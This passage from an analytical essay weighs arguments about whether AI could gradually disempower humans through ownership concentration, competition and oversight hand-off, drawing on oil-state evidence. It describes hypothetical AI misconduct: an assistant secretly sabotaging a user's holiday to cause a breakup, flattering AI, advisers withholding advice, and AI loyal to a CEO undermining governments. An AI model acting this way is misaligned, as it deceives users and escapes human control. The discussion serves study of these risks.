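Davidson's description of how this might happen also resembles that camp's. He writes that nobody would have to seize power, because elites could let markets, competition and cultural change run their course and everyone else would lose influence. He finds this much more convincing than the disempowerment of all humans, and compares it to the structural arguments in *The Intelligence Curse*. He also thinks people could own enough capital to live on without wages, although he expects ownership to be highly concentrated.

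His dilemma therefore supports the technical diagnosis only for the case in which humanity as a whole loses influence. The other outcome would be just as structural even if it is classified as "power concentration", because it would still come about through the ordinary adoption of AI.

### Whether handing over decisions is bad

Davidson expects well-aligned AI to do better than human officials, and thinks keeping it from taking control could be a grave mistake. Kulveit and colleagues worry that institutions might come to see human decision-making as a security risk. Davidson replies that this view could be sensible, and compares humans making decisions in a world run mostly by AI to a ten-year-old making big ones.

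Greenblatt likewise sees no problem in letting AI make the decisions. He cares about who ultimately gets to spend the profits. An investor may not know what her fund manager is buying this week, but the money is still hers if she can withdraw it or replace the manager. On this view, people lose control when they can no longer change the goals or take back what is theirs.

This is a good reason not to measure disempowerment by counting the decisions AI makes. A hospital that lets a reliable system schedule its operations may have more control over its waiting lists than before. But the comparison with a fund manager assumes that the client can find out whether the manager is cheating her and can go to court if he is. People who hand most of their government over to AI may have no such outside help.

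They also need to know that the AI is faithful, and checking could be expensive even if the AI is perfectly aligned. One critic of Greenblatt expects high-quality checks to remain extremely costly, so that those who skip the checks and trust their systems will win. The alignment tax would then include the cost of finding out whether it is safe to hand over control, and premise 1 could be false even if engineers had aligned the AI.

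The same critic imagines a faithful AI offering to build a more powerful successor that has a 90 percent chance of being aligned. Its principal accepts because refusing would mean losing to a rival. If people took ten such gambles and the risks were independent, the chance that every successor was aligned would be about 35 percent. Greenblatt counts failures of this kind as a one-time reduction in people's chances. That is plausible if each generation of AI gets better at aligning the next, as Davidson hopes, but not if every generation carries the same risk.

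### Faithful advice to unwise people

Steven Byrnes, who also researches AI safety, is torn about the argument. He agrees that people don't want bad things to happen, so they will ask their AI what is coming and what they can do about it. But he also proposes a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom": if people lack wisdom, an AI that merely satisfies their preferences won't create any.

Byrnes questions whether faithful service leads to good results. Someone may want to be safe in twenty years but also want to avoid causing trouble today, keep her religious beliefs, or avoid thinking about a painful subject. An AI that respects her current wishes may leave her worse off later. According to Byrnes, her later unhappiness doesn't prove that the AI was unfaithful, because no AI could have satisfied all her wishes. An AI can also influence which wish she follows by drawing her attention to a choice's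 benefits or drawbacks.

Developers could build AI that gives more weight to the wishes people would endorse on reflection. Byrnes thinks this might work, but then the wisdom comes from the developers, and customers who are not yet wise may prefer a different product. This approach also raises a question of control, because the AI would be steering people toward views they don't yet hold. If it steers them badly, they may not be able to correct it, so developers would have to get it right the first time.

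Another participant in the discussion replied that people who listen to good advice will keep their influence even if others ignore it. If only 1 percent listened properly, humans might end up with a hundredth of the influence they could have had. That would be a very large loss, but it would happen once, and the people who listened could then help the rest. Greenblatt similarly can imagine many people being deluded, but not every shareholder, director and official failing to ask for advice before it is too late.

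Byrnes answered that some problems can be solved only if nearly everyone is sensible. If half of the decision-makers let their AI negotiate a treaty to stop a race to remove human oversight, but the other half think the idea is stupid and stay out, the race goes on. Similarly, if half the officials in a government ask their AI how to avoid banning tests early in a pandemic, but the other half ask how to follow the rules and avoid embarrassment, testing may well remain illegal.

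Greenblatt's side has the better case where people can protect themselves individually, for example by choosing a trustworthy AI to manage their investments, so Byrnes's objection doesn't refute premise 2 in general. But Byrnes has the better case where one careless group can harm everyone, because a warning heard by only a few people may not be enough.

Davidson describes a related scenario while trying to make the best case for the view he rejects. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of others that adapt their models for particular markets. These companies sell AI that flatters users in increasingly subtle ways. Users come to think that AI may reasonably pursue its own projects, however pointless, and that events 20 years away don't matter. Truthful AI remains on sale, but most people regard its warnings as an attack on their status. The shrinking minority who heed them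 keep some control for a while.

Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected. But the scenario assumes that misaligned AI offers such large competitive advantages that even the sensible minority has to use it. Premise 1 is therefore false here, so the scenario doesn't show that people would lose control if faithful AI were both available and competitive.

Kulveit also argues that an AI adviser might withhold advice its user needs. The adviser may know that the user is losing power and that only a sweeping reform of government would help. But if the government oversees the adviser and the law forbids it from helping to destabilize the state, the adviser might politely decline to go into details and offer mental health tips instead. Such an adviser is not fully faithful in Greenblatt's sense, because it answers partly to someone else. The example still matters in practice because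 governments and companies have reasons to restrict what AI tells people about opposing them.

### When a person's own wants conflict

Premise 1 assumes that there is a fact about what serving a person means. In *The self-unalignment problem*, Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar (2023) argue that there often isn't, because a person's wants conflict. They picture a person as parts that share an understanding of the world but have different goals, with some process that turns those goals into action. "What the person wants" could mean the result of that process, what the parts want, or the result of a better process that leaves no part worse off than it has to be.

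Each meaning can go wrong. Suppose someone asks an AI to help her be more productive at work. If the AI follows her request literally, it might make her care less about friends, family, sports and art, since these take time away from work. That change would conflict with other things she values.

The result may be no better if the AI looks beyond the request and acts on what it infers the user wants. In another of their examples, a man asks for help choosing a holiday destination for himself and his partner. The AI simulates years of his inner deliberations and concludes that he stays in the relationship out of fear and would really prefer to leave, so it books somewhere horrible to provoke a breakup.

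A third approach is to have the AI learn everything about the person, including how she makes decisions, and then give all the parts of her mind more time and ability to think. But some values may be harder to compute than others, so the parts may not develop equally. The outcome might depend more on how the AI scales up the parts than on what the person originally wanted.

Kulveit and Hadshar think that leaving this problem to more capable future AI won't work, for two reasons. First, today's AI systems have to deal with people whose wants conflict, and so will every system between now and the most powerful ones. Second, an AI that could reliably help people work out what they want, without spoiling the process, would already have to be well aligned.

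A commenter on the 2025 paper replied that people can simply tell AI not to extrapolate their values into cases where they end up dead or tortured. This would help with extreme outcomes if AI follows instructions well, but it would not settle the holiday example. Kulveit noted in the same discussion that AI systems already extrapolate people's values a good deal, sometimes with surprisingly sane results, and said that people might get lucky.

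Strategy-stealing suggests a stronger reply, which is that an AI can keep someone in control without settling all her inner conflicts. It only has to preserve her ability to decide later, which serves most of her competing wants. If she wants both a career and a family, for example, losing influence over her own life would set back both.

This reply covers most conflicts, but some wants directly oppose keeping control, such as the wish to avoid being bothered with decisions or to stay loyal to an organization that is increasingly taking over one's life. An AI that always overrides these wants imposes a judgment about which wants count, while one that always follows them could let its principal give up control one convenient step at a time. Because of the self-unalignment problem, people could therefore gradually lose influence even if their AI does nothing they would call disobedient.

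### The cost of coordination

Duvenaud still worries that, even with faithful AI, coordination may be so difficult that rivals knowingly fall into the trap. He isn't certain, and thinks it depends on whether collective problems become easier or harder to solve when everyone gets smarter at once.

He imagines, for example, neighboring states in an arms race, each represented by an AGI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate a settlement, or they might race to commit to positions they cannot abandon, so that the others have to give way. A state with a less capable diplomat might refuse a complicated power-sharing agreement because it suspects the agreement would eventually leave it powerless.

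Kosoy had suggested in her discussion with Critch that if each AI is faithful but bad at cooperating, people can ask it to design one that cooperates better. The AI systems would also have reason to become more cooperative themselves if they thought there was even a small chance that others would do the same. She thought it plausible that this would reduce the problem of cooperation to single-single alignment, but called for more research.

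Other replies depend on only a few parties having to agree. Davidson points out that only a few states and companies lead in AI, and that governments can regulate the companies. Cooperation is easier to sustain because the leaders deal with one another repeatedly, so each can punish the others for breaking an agreement. If cooperation still failed, he thinks leaders could wait in bunkers, or as digital copies of their brains, while their AI delegates fought, and then take control of what the delegates had won.

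The researcher Carl Shulman made a similar argument in reply to Critch. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan had economic output of more than $40 trillion and China more than $14 trillion, out of a world total above $130 trillion. AI and computing were even more concentrated among these powers. They have regulated companies and invaded small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. Shulman expects that if AI advisers warned these powers that everyone, including their leaders, was about to die, the powers could bargain and bear even a large alignment tax.

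Shulman adds that this could change if AI allowed small companies and countries to match the great powers before anyone could stop them. This resembles the situation in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, where many owners have AGI and the first attack decides the outcome. The two sides may therefore disagree mainly about how many actors will have the strongest AI and whether anyone can recover from a first strike, and less about how people behave in a given situation. Neither Duvenaud's example nor the replies to it show how difficult coordination will be once many actors are involved.

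Greenblatt goes further and doubts that coordination is necessary. He concedes that separate, selfish attempts to gain power could in principle leave every human with almost nothing, even if AI is faithful. But he doesn't see a plausible way for this to happen, and he thinks Kulveit and colleagues don't provide one. His argument relies heavily on the strategy-stealing assumption, so his confidence is justified only where people can protect themselves and copy what their rivals do.

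### Which humans keep control

If all the premises are true and people succeed when they act on the warnings, the argument shows that some humans keep control. One dictator with faithful AI would be enough to make that conclusion true. Premise 3 is about people who already have power, and none of the premises specifies how many such people there are.

Greenblatt writes that the typical person shouldn't find his argument reassuring. But he thinks the people in control could cheaply keep everyone else alive, since feeding all humans costs about 1 percent of the world's economic output today, and that share would shrink as AI made the economy grow. A critic objected that letting everyone live as comfortably as they do now would take closer to 100 percent of today's output. Greenblatt answered that he meant only survival. Even survival would depend on whether the people in control wanted to pay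 for it.

Strategy-stealing doesn't help the majority either, because it only preserves the shares that people start with. In the earlier example, humans have 99 units of influence and an unfaithful AI has 1. If 60 of the human units come from work and 39 from property, and AI makes the work worthless while nothing else changes, humans still hold 39 of the remaining 40 units. Humanity's share falls only from 99 to 97.5 percent, but people who had only their work to offer now have nothing to invest, and even a perfectly faithful AI cannot copy a strategy for them without resources.

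The conclusion that most people keep control also requires that most people own property or have some other secure claim on resources, that they have AI that answers to them, and that the law protects both. Greenblatt proposes that people have AI representatives to look after their interests within the organizations that affect them. He says it would be a crux for him if good representation of this kind were unlikely.

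## The case that ownership of AI decides who keeps influence

Supporters of the ownership version can accept that developers will make AI faithful. What worries them is that AI would mostly be faithful to a few owners and rulers. In outline, they argue as follows:

1. When AI replaces human work, the income from that work goes to whoever owns the AI.
2. Owners and rulers then need other people less, whether as workers, taxpayers or soldiers.
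3. People whom owners and rulers no longer need lose their bargaining power, and later their political voice.
4. Obedient AI speeds this up, because owners and rulers no longer have to win other people's cooperation.
5. Therefore, most people lose their influence to those who own or command AI.

The conclusion is about most people, not humanity as a whole, so it is compatible with Davidson's view that a small group could stay in control.

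Drago and Laine call this process the intelligence curse. The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries with large oil or mineral deposits to be badly governed. A government funded by oil can neglect its schools because its income doesn't depend on a skilled population. Drago and Laine expect companies and governments that get their income from AI to have just as little reason to invest in people.

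The argument is only partly about money. The essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* stresses that "capital" includes factories and data centers. Its main concern is that society will have less reason to care about people, while those who already hold power will become more effective and harder to displace.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) describes the change from the elite's point of view. Investors, skilled professionals and workers have always depended on one another. If AI and robots end that dependence, the elite will have a reason to undo reforms such as public education and no reason to support a basic income for displaced workers. Carvalho presents this outcome as unlikely but catastrophic.

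### Where the income goes

Machines have replaced workers for more than two centuries without making human labor worthless, so supporters of premise 1 have to explain why AI would be different. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that machines have so far needed people to work with them. As companies add machines, labor becomes scarcer relative to machines and wages tend to rise. But if AI and robots can do everything that workers do, owners can keep adding machines without hiring anyone, and nearly all income eventually goes to capital.

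An invented example shows how this could affect the poorer half of a population. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, with 60 going to wages and 40 to owners of capital. The poorer half gets 20 units in wages and 1 unit from capital (2.5 percent of capital income), for a total of 21.

AI then triples output to 300 units, but wages fall to 5 percent of output, or 15 units. The poorer half still earns a third of all wages and owns 2.5 percent of the capital, so it receives 12.1 units, or 4 percent of output. Its income is 42 percent lower than before.

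Now suppose a public fund holds 30 percent of all capital and pays out its income equally to everyone. The poorer half gets half of these payments and keeps 2.5 percent of the remaining private capital. Its income rises to 52.7 units, or 17.6 percent of output.

| | Before AI | With AI, no fund | With AI and the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total output** | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| **Poorer half: wages** | 20 | 5 | 5 |
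| **Poorer half: own capital** | 1 | 7.13 | 4.99 |
| **Poorer half: fund payments** | 0 | 0 | 42.75 |
| **Poorer half: total** | 21 | 12.13 | 52.74 |
| **Share of output** | 21% | 4% | 17.6% |

A much smaller fund, holding 6.6 percent of capital, would keep the poorer half's income at 21 units and so prevent poverty from getting worse. Keeping the poorer half's share of output at 21 percent would take a fund holding about 37.6 percent of capital. Even with the 30 percent fund, the richer half's income rises from 79 to about 247 units.

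The fund does not restore the bargaining power that people had as workers. If wages reflect what work adds to output, a strike by the poorer half could have cut output by at least 20 units out of 100 before AI, but by only about 5 out of 300 with it. The fund also provides 81 percent of the poorer half's income, so anyone who can change its rules can threaten most of that income, and the recipients have little to withhold in return.

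The fund also does not automatically give people control of companies. With 30 percent of the shares, it might be the largest shareholder in many of them, but its trustees would cast the votes. If the government appoints the trustees, the influence goes to the government.

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described a similar outcome in an interview with 80,000 Hours. In her scenario, voters elect whichever candidate offers the best material benefits, and they are happy to go along because they are getting rich. Meanwhile, a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people hear and believe.

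In the example, the poorer half keeps its 2.5 percent of private capital, which requires its savings to grow as fast as everyone else's. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarizes an argument that they would. AI would do all the work, including founding companies, so nobody could get ahead by working. Everyone would also have about equally good AI investment advice and so earn the same return. Inequality would then stay at the level it had when AI took over.

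Trammell and Patel expect inequality to grow instead, partly because the rich save more of their income and can invest in private companies that are closed to ordinary savers. For example, if the poorer half's capital grew by 6 percent a year and the richer half's by 8 percent, the poorer half's share would fall from 2.5 to 1 percent in 50 years. Trammell and Patel think preventing this would require steeply progressive taxes on capital and enough international coordination to stop owners from moving it abroad.

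Control of the AI industry is already concentrated. According to Governing Transformative AI's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Nvidia accounted for 83 percent of the value of AI chips sold in the first quarter of 2026, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced semiconductors. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Ownership of these companies is spread more widely than control, because many ordinary people hold shares through pension funds and receive some of the profits without having any real say in what the companies build.

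### Who chooses what AI is for

Whether wages fall to 5 percent of output depends partly on what kind of AI companies build. In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that new technology does not automatically make most people better off. In Carvalho's summary, its effect on wages depends on whether workers can bargain and strike, and whether the technology replaces them or makes them more productive.

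Owners may choose to replace workers even when society gains little. Suppose a worker costs $30 an hour and a machine does the job equally well for $28. The owner saves $2 an hour by buying the machine, while the worker loses $30 an hour until she finds another job. Acemoglu and Johnson call this "so-so automation". Cyrus McCormick's molding machines helped him break a union but did not even save money.

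Acemoglu and Johnson want developers to aim for "machine usefulness", meaning AI that helps people do more. For example, they would favor an AI that explains a fault to an electrician over a robot that repairs the wiring without her. This is a design remedy for a problem they attribute to who holds power.

The approach is most promising while people still do some parts of a job better than AI. In 2023 Acemoglu and Johnson thought AI was unlikely to cause mass unemployment, while Carvalho considers what would happen if AI advanced faster and further. If AI could safely do the electrician's whole job for a tenth of her wage, employing her with an AI assistant would cost more than replacing her. Someone would have to pay the difference, much like an alignment tax.

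The public has had little part in these choices. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that nobody voted for companies to build AI that can replace people. It discusses a project in which Anthropic, the AI company Amodei runs, and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles for Anthropic's model Claude. Participants could influence how Claude behaved but not whether Anthropic built it, and Anthropic decided what to do with their answers. Amodei has said that AI must be governed by legitimate democratic processes and that society must have a say in its use.

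This criticism would still apply if Anthropic's employees owned the whole company, because they too could decide to build such AI without asking anyone else. The criticism supports public control over what companies develop more than it supports wider shareholding.

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that AI developed in an economy that pursues endless growth is unlikely to serve human wellbeing or the environment. They quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who expects rich people to use AI to replace workers and adds, "That's not AI's fault, that is the capitalist system". Their proposals include treating AI as a commons, limiting resource use, and favoring AI tools that support people's autonomy over AI agents that act on their own.

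They also claim that developing AGI in such an economy would train the AI to pursue exponential growth. That does not follow from the economy's goals alone, because a company that wants to grow as fast as possible may still build a system that only translates documents. A publicly owned company may also pursue growth as hard as a private one, so the argument supports changing owners' goals more than it supports changing ownership.

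### What happens to people nobody needs

Losing wages and losing influence are different harms. *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* argues that people will become poor and, at the same time, lose their bargaining position, and that the political system will then have too little reason to represent them. A government could prevent the poverty with generous payments and still leave people with no way to insist on being paid.

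History gives this some support. Carvalho thinks the advanced economies built their welfare states to stave off the threat of socialist revolution created by the upheaval of the Industrial Revolution. If that is right, governments provided pensions and public education partly because ordinary people were dangerous to ignore. An elite with automated factories and police would have less to fear from them.

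Retired people are a counterexample to a simple version of premise 3. They do little paid work, yet governments court their votes and protect their pensions, so influence can outlast economic usefulness. But retired people live among workers who expect to retire and have an interest in keeping the same promises. Nobody has tried a system in which almost everyone is in the position of retired people.

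The ownership version differs most from the technical diagnosis in premise 4. Today, a president who wants to stay in office after losing an election needs officers to arrest her opponents, officials to falsify the results and technicians to shut down the phone network. Any of them could refuse, stall or warn a journalist. If AI did all these jobs and obeyed her, she would need hardly anyone's consent. *Extreme power concentration* similarly argues that even if AI reliably does what its operators want, it could give them immense power by replacing the people they used to need.

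So a technical success could make the political problem worse. How much worse would depend on whose orders the AI accepts. If the president's AI refused illegal orders, she would again need people to carry them out.

### The evidence from oil states

Countries that depend on oil income offer the closest existing test of premises 2 and 3. Political scientists call them rentier states, because their governments rely more on income from a resource than on taxes on their citizens' earnings. Kulveit and colleagues consider a comparable case, in which states are funded mainly by taxes on AI profits.

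In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He found that oil exports were strongly associated with authoritarian rule, and not only in the Middle East. Other mineral exports had a similar effect, but agricultural exports didn't. Ross considered several explanations, including that oil revenue lets governments keep taxes low and spend generously, which weakens demand for democracy, and that it lets them spend more on internal security.

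Comparisons between countries can mislead, however. A country with oil and a long history of autocracy may be autocratic today for reasons that have nothing to do with oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid this problem in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) by following the same countries over long periods, in some cases since the nineteenth century. They found that countries did not generally become more authoritarian as they relied more on resources, and many of their tests pointed toward a benefit for democracy.

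Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the effect of oil had changed. Before the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil. Many governments then nationalized their oil industries and collected far more of the money. Andersen and Ross reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil had hindered transitions to democracy since about 1980 but not before.

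Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes found in *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* (2015) that oil wealth helped autocracies survive mainly by protecting them from rival autocrats, not by preventing democracy. They also found that dictatorships with more oil income spent more on their militaries, which may have deterred coups.

Together, these studies support a limited form of the analogy. Oil money probably helps rulers keep power, at least when they collect the money themselves. The studies give much less support to the idea that oil turns democracies into dictatorships.

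The timing that Andersen and Ross emphasize also matters for AI. Oil is fixed in place and usually owned by the state, while AI profits go first to private companies that can move some of their business abroad. A government doesn't become a rentier state just because companies on its territory are profitable. If it fails to tax them, the greater danger is that it can no longer afford to serve its citizens, rather than that it can ignore them.

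Norway is the hard case for the ownership version because it shows that large revenues from a resource need not destroy a strong democracy. Norway had parliamentary government from 1884 and universal suffrage from 1913, well before companies found large oil reserves off its coast in 1969. The state taxes oil profits heavily and puts much of its oil revenue into a public fund, and the country has remained one of the world's most democratic.

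But Norway has never stopped needing its people. Most adults work and pay taxes, and the oil industry relies on Norwegian engineers and crews. Norway therefore shows what happens when an established democracy receives a lot of resource money, but not what would happen if it could also do without its workers.

Qatar and the United Arab Emirates come closer on that second point. Citizens are a small minority there, and foreign workers do most private-sector work. The governments give citizens generous benefits but little political power. The comparison with AI is imperfect, since neither country was a democracy before oil made it rich. Still, these citizens show that people can live very well on resource income while having little say in how their country is run.

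With AI, a country like Norway or the United States would have both old democratic institutions and rulers who could do without most people's labor. No oil state has had both, so the evidence from oil cannot show which would matter more.

### Whether human owners would stay in charge

The ownership version assumes that owners keep control of what they own. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) disputes this, using the history of the landed aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats controlled the political system and owned most of their societies' capital, which was mainly land. Industry needed huge investments, so they seemed well placed to dominate it, but within 100 to 200 years they had become a minor force.

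The essay gives several reasons why human owners could go the same way:

- *New forms of capital.* Factories and railways grew much faster in value than farmland. Today's owners might similarly hold the wrong assets if future wealth comes from kinds of capital that don't yet exist.
- *Limits of diversification.* Owners could try to hold a share of everything, but no index fund covers every startup. Some of the fastest-growing companies also need so little outside money that investors never get a chance to buy in.
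- *Leakage.* A landlord could charge a tenant farmer nearly all his surplus, because both knew what the land would yield. He couldn't do this to a factory owner, who knew far more than he did about what the site was worth. Human investors may know even less about what their AI systems could earn.
- *Weak control.* Managers know their company and think about it every day, while shareholders own small parts of many companies. The gap would widen if the managers were AI systems that think faster than their owners.

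When some new wealth goes to people other than existing owners, the owners' losses compound. If wealth renews itself in rounds and existing owners capture 99 percent of the new wealth each time, the original owners would hold about half of it after 69 rounds. If they captured only 50 percent, they would hold about 3 percent after five rounds. According to the essay, incumbents today probably capture less than half, and faster growth shortens the rounds.

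Owners could lose most of their share without becoming poor. If their share falls to 3 percent while the economy grows 100-fold, they will have three times as much as before. The essay predicts that most people will live better than today for a long time, while their influence over the future shrinks toward nothing.

Davidson reaches almost the opposite conclusion in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He asks why AI would own anything. If AI systems earn no wages, all income is capital income and goes to humans. If they earn wages, people can make more of them until those wages barely cover the cost of running them. For example, if an AI worker earns $5 an hour and its computing power costs $1, running more copies is profitable until the wage falls to about $1, which goes to whoever owns the computers. If AI wages stay high anyway, Davidson thinks humans could easily tax them at more than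 50 percent.

He also sees no competitive pressure to let AI own capital. An owner who wants to compete can let her AI make as much money as possible, without ever checking in, and still keep the money herself.

This reply exposes a weakness in the comparison with the aristocracy. The industrialists who displaced the landowners were people, who could legally own factories and keep the profits. If AI cannot own anything, any wealth that today's owners lose goes to other humans, such as the founders of new companies. Ownership could become more or less concentrated, but humanity as a whole would lose nothing.

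Good AI investment advice would also help with the first of the problems above. An aristocrat in 1800 might not have understood steam engines, but a saver with a faithful and capable AI could learn of promising new industries as soon as anyone else. The advice would not help her invest in a company that doesn't want her money, and it would not help people who have no savings. Even having investments may not be enough, since Duvenaud's monkeys owned index funds that did not save them when the rent rose.

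The problem of weak control, that owners may stay rich but lose power, is harder for Davidson to dismiss. For example, Britain's aristocratic Grosvenor family is still very rich from its London land, but the House of Lords lost its power to block most laws in 1911. Human owners might likewise receive dividends for generations from companies they no longer direct.

Davidson answers that faithful AI would act in the owner's interest, and he explicitly excludes sabotage by misaligned AI. On this point the ownership version depends on the technical diagnosis, because legal ownership gives people control only if the AI systems that manage their property do what the owners want. If the systems don't, everyone could own shares in companies and still have no control over them.

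His proposal to tax AI wages also assumes that humans still control the state and can enforce its laws. That is plausible early on, when governments could set up the tax before they depend on AI. But using the tax to argue that humans will keep control later would be circular.

### Whether AI may hold property

Much of this dispute depends on whether AI systems may own property, a legal question that governments have not yet had to settle. *Consider granting AIs freedom* discusses giving them many of the rights of adult humans, including self-ownership and the right to make contracts. Partly for safety reasons, it suggests that people could grant autonomy to AI agents that ask for it and bring them into the legal system, instead of trying to prevent agents from ever gaining autonomy.

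If governments did this, leakage would become a direct way for ownership to pass from humans to AIs. An AI that kept even a small profit could reinvest it, and it would never have to retire or divide its estate among heirs. Davidson's argument would then depend on low AI wages or high taxes, because AIs would no longer be excluded from ownership.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose an intermediate arrangement, a new type of company called the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. AI systems would run it, identifiable humans would own it, and it could own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. The proposal is meant to make it easier to establish who is responsible when an AI agent does harm, which is difficult because agents can copy themselves, merge and disappear.

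An A-corp would work roughly as follows:

1. The human owner gives a secure digital certificate to an AI manager.
2. The manager can use it to sign contracts or spend money, and can give other AI systems limited permissions.
3. Actions without the certificate have no legal effect, so the law can trace every valid action to a company and its owner.
4. If the company causes harm, it may have to pay damages. Its AI managers need its money and computing power for their own goals, so they have a reason to obey the law.

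Humans remain the legal owners under this arrangement. But the design implies that the AI managers pursue goals of their own, and Arbel and colleagues expect an A-corp's goals to match those of its top AI managers. Owners would have someone to hold responsible when things go wrong, but they might not decide what the company does. A-corps could therefore reduce fraud and accidents while leaving owners with less control over their companies.

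A ban on AI property would not close that gap either, because an AI could manage assets in the name of a human who collects the income and asks no questions. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* proposes a stricter rule against AI systems that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves independently of people. According to the paper, companies have little direct commercial reason to build such systems, but they might give AI more autonomy one step at a time. It suggests requiring human oversight, or at least systems that humans can audit.

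### Owning AI and commanding force

Owners keep their property only as long as somebody enforces their rights. A government can take a billionaire's data centers in a day by sending soldiers. Anyone who argues that ownership of AI decides who keeps influence therefore has to say whether the people to worry about are those who own AI or those who command armies and police, possibly with AI's help.

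In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) estimates a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and developers solve alignment. Most of that risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who joins forces with a leading AI company.

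Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8 percent. The figure is low mainly because the company's own government would probably notice the company's growing power and could step in. That is much lower than 23 percent, but still about a third of the total if the routes don't overlap.

These numbers combine nonplus's gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and the ranges are wide. They also don't measure the chance of structural disempowerment, because some of the routes involve a deliberate seizure of power, and the forecast would exclude a world in which 10,000 wealthy owners hold nearly all the influence. The forecast does illustrate one claim of the political-economic camp, since alignment is solved in every scenario it covers.

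Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, explains how a company might overpower its government. The leading AI companies are now only a few months apart, but if AI began to speed up AI research enormously, that gap could become a vast advantage in capability. The police and the military might then have to rely on the leading company's AI for protection, because nothing else could defend against it. If the company had trained that AI to be loyal to its chief executive, the government would in effect be run by double agents. The company could also keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons.

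Cotra and nonplus thus disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A government can stop a company if it notices the danger in time and has forces that don't depend on the company. Both conditions are more likely if AI progresses slowly. One of Cotra's readers thinks governments are more likely to take over AI companies, partly or completely, which would give the power to a few officials.

The British East India Company is a precedent for a company having its own army. Gautam Mukunda recounts its history in *AI компаниите се борят за властта на правителствата*, the Bulgarian version of a column for Bloomberg. At its height the company had about 260,000 soldiers who swore loyalty to it, roughly twice as many as the British army had. It also collected taxes and ran courts. In the 1770s nearly a quarter of the members of the House of Commons owned its shares or took its money. Britain nationalized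 the company after the Indian uprising of 1857 and took over its army.

The state did win in the end, as nonplus would expect, but only after the company had plundered and ruled much of India for more than a century. The company raised taxes in Bengal during the famine of 1769 and 1770, which killed at least a million people. Its influence in Parliament also shows how ownership and command can merge, because those who should have restrained the company were often profiting from it.

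Wider share ownership would have done little for the people of Bengal, and it would do little against a company or president in command of an obedient AI police force. Cotra's proposals address that kind of command directly. She wants companies to offer for sale any model they use internally, so that nobody has a secret advantage. She also wants them to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop the chief executive from secretly changing that training. The training would be a design remedy, but Cotra thinks someone outside the company would have to verify it.

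## The case that competition leaves owners little choice

The competition argument holds that firms and states that keep people involved in decisions lose to those that don't. A chief executive who insists on human review loses customers to faster rivals, and a general who insists on it loses battles. On this view, new owners would soon act like the old ones because they would face the same pressure.

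The argument also applies to owners and rulers, who are safe under the ownership version. They might knowingly give up control, because each would lose even more by being the only one to keep it.

### Why it may not matter who takes part

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Critch describes what he calls a robust agent-agnostic process, which tends to reach the same end no matter who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and he catches up. The person in front may change several times. It may even be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to keep one friend from reaching the restaurant.

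Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the concept, explains it in terms of roles. To understand why a market fails, he would look first at whether it has monopolies, regulation and unions, and then at what particular firms do.

Critch's main example is a network of automated companies that he calls the production web. In his first story:

1. Companies buy software that can manage staff, and managers use it to automate most of their own work.
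2. Companies that don't automate fall behind.
3. The automated companies trade more and more with one another and need less and less from anyone else.
4. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, so nobody can prove in court that they do harm.
5. Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time everyone is sure, people depend on the companies too much to stop them.
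6. The companies eventually use up farmland, water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

In a second story, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In a third, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries follow or lose importance. All three stories end the same way because slower producers lose business to faster ones.

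Critch also tells two war stories in which a human in the loop makes no difference. In both, two countries threaten to annihilate each other if attacked, and one country's warning system malfunctions. Everyone dies, whether computers retaliate automatically or human officers see the same false alarm and follow their orders to retaliate.

Critch thinks people should do the technical work of building AI systems with strong preferences against marginalizing humans, and should also reduce competitive pressure. He considers both arguably necessary, and says researchers still have to work out how much competitive pressure is tolerable.

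His stories can't show that competition would be enough on its own, because they combine it with unfaithful AI. In every version of the production web, the companies' true objectives are networks of parameters that nobody understands. Christiano's objection still stands: a faithful company could automate just as fully, join the same trades and spend the profits as its shareholders wish.

### A game of keeping oversight or handing off

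A simple game separates the effect of competition from the rest of the story. Two companies each decide whether to keep human oversight or hand their decisions off to AI. The table shows what each company earns in arbitrary units, with company A's payoff first:

| | B keeps oversight | B hands off |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps oversight** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A hands off** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps oversight, A earns 4 by handing off and 3 by keeping it. If B hands off, A earns 2 by handing off and 1 by keeping oversight. A does better by handing off whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both hand off and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had kept oversight.

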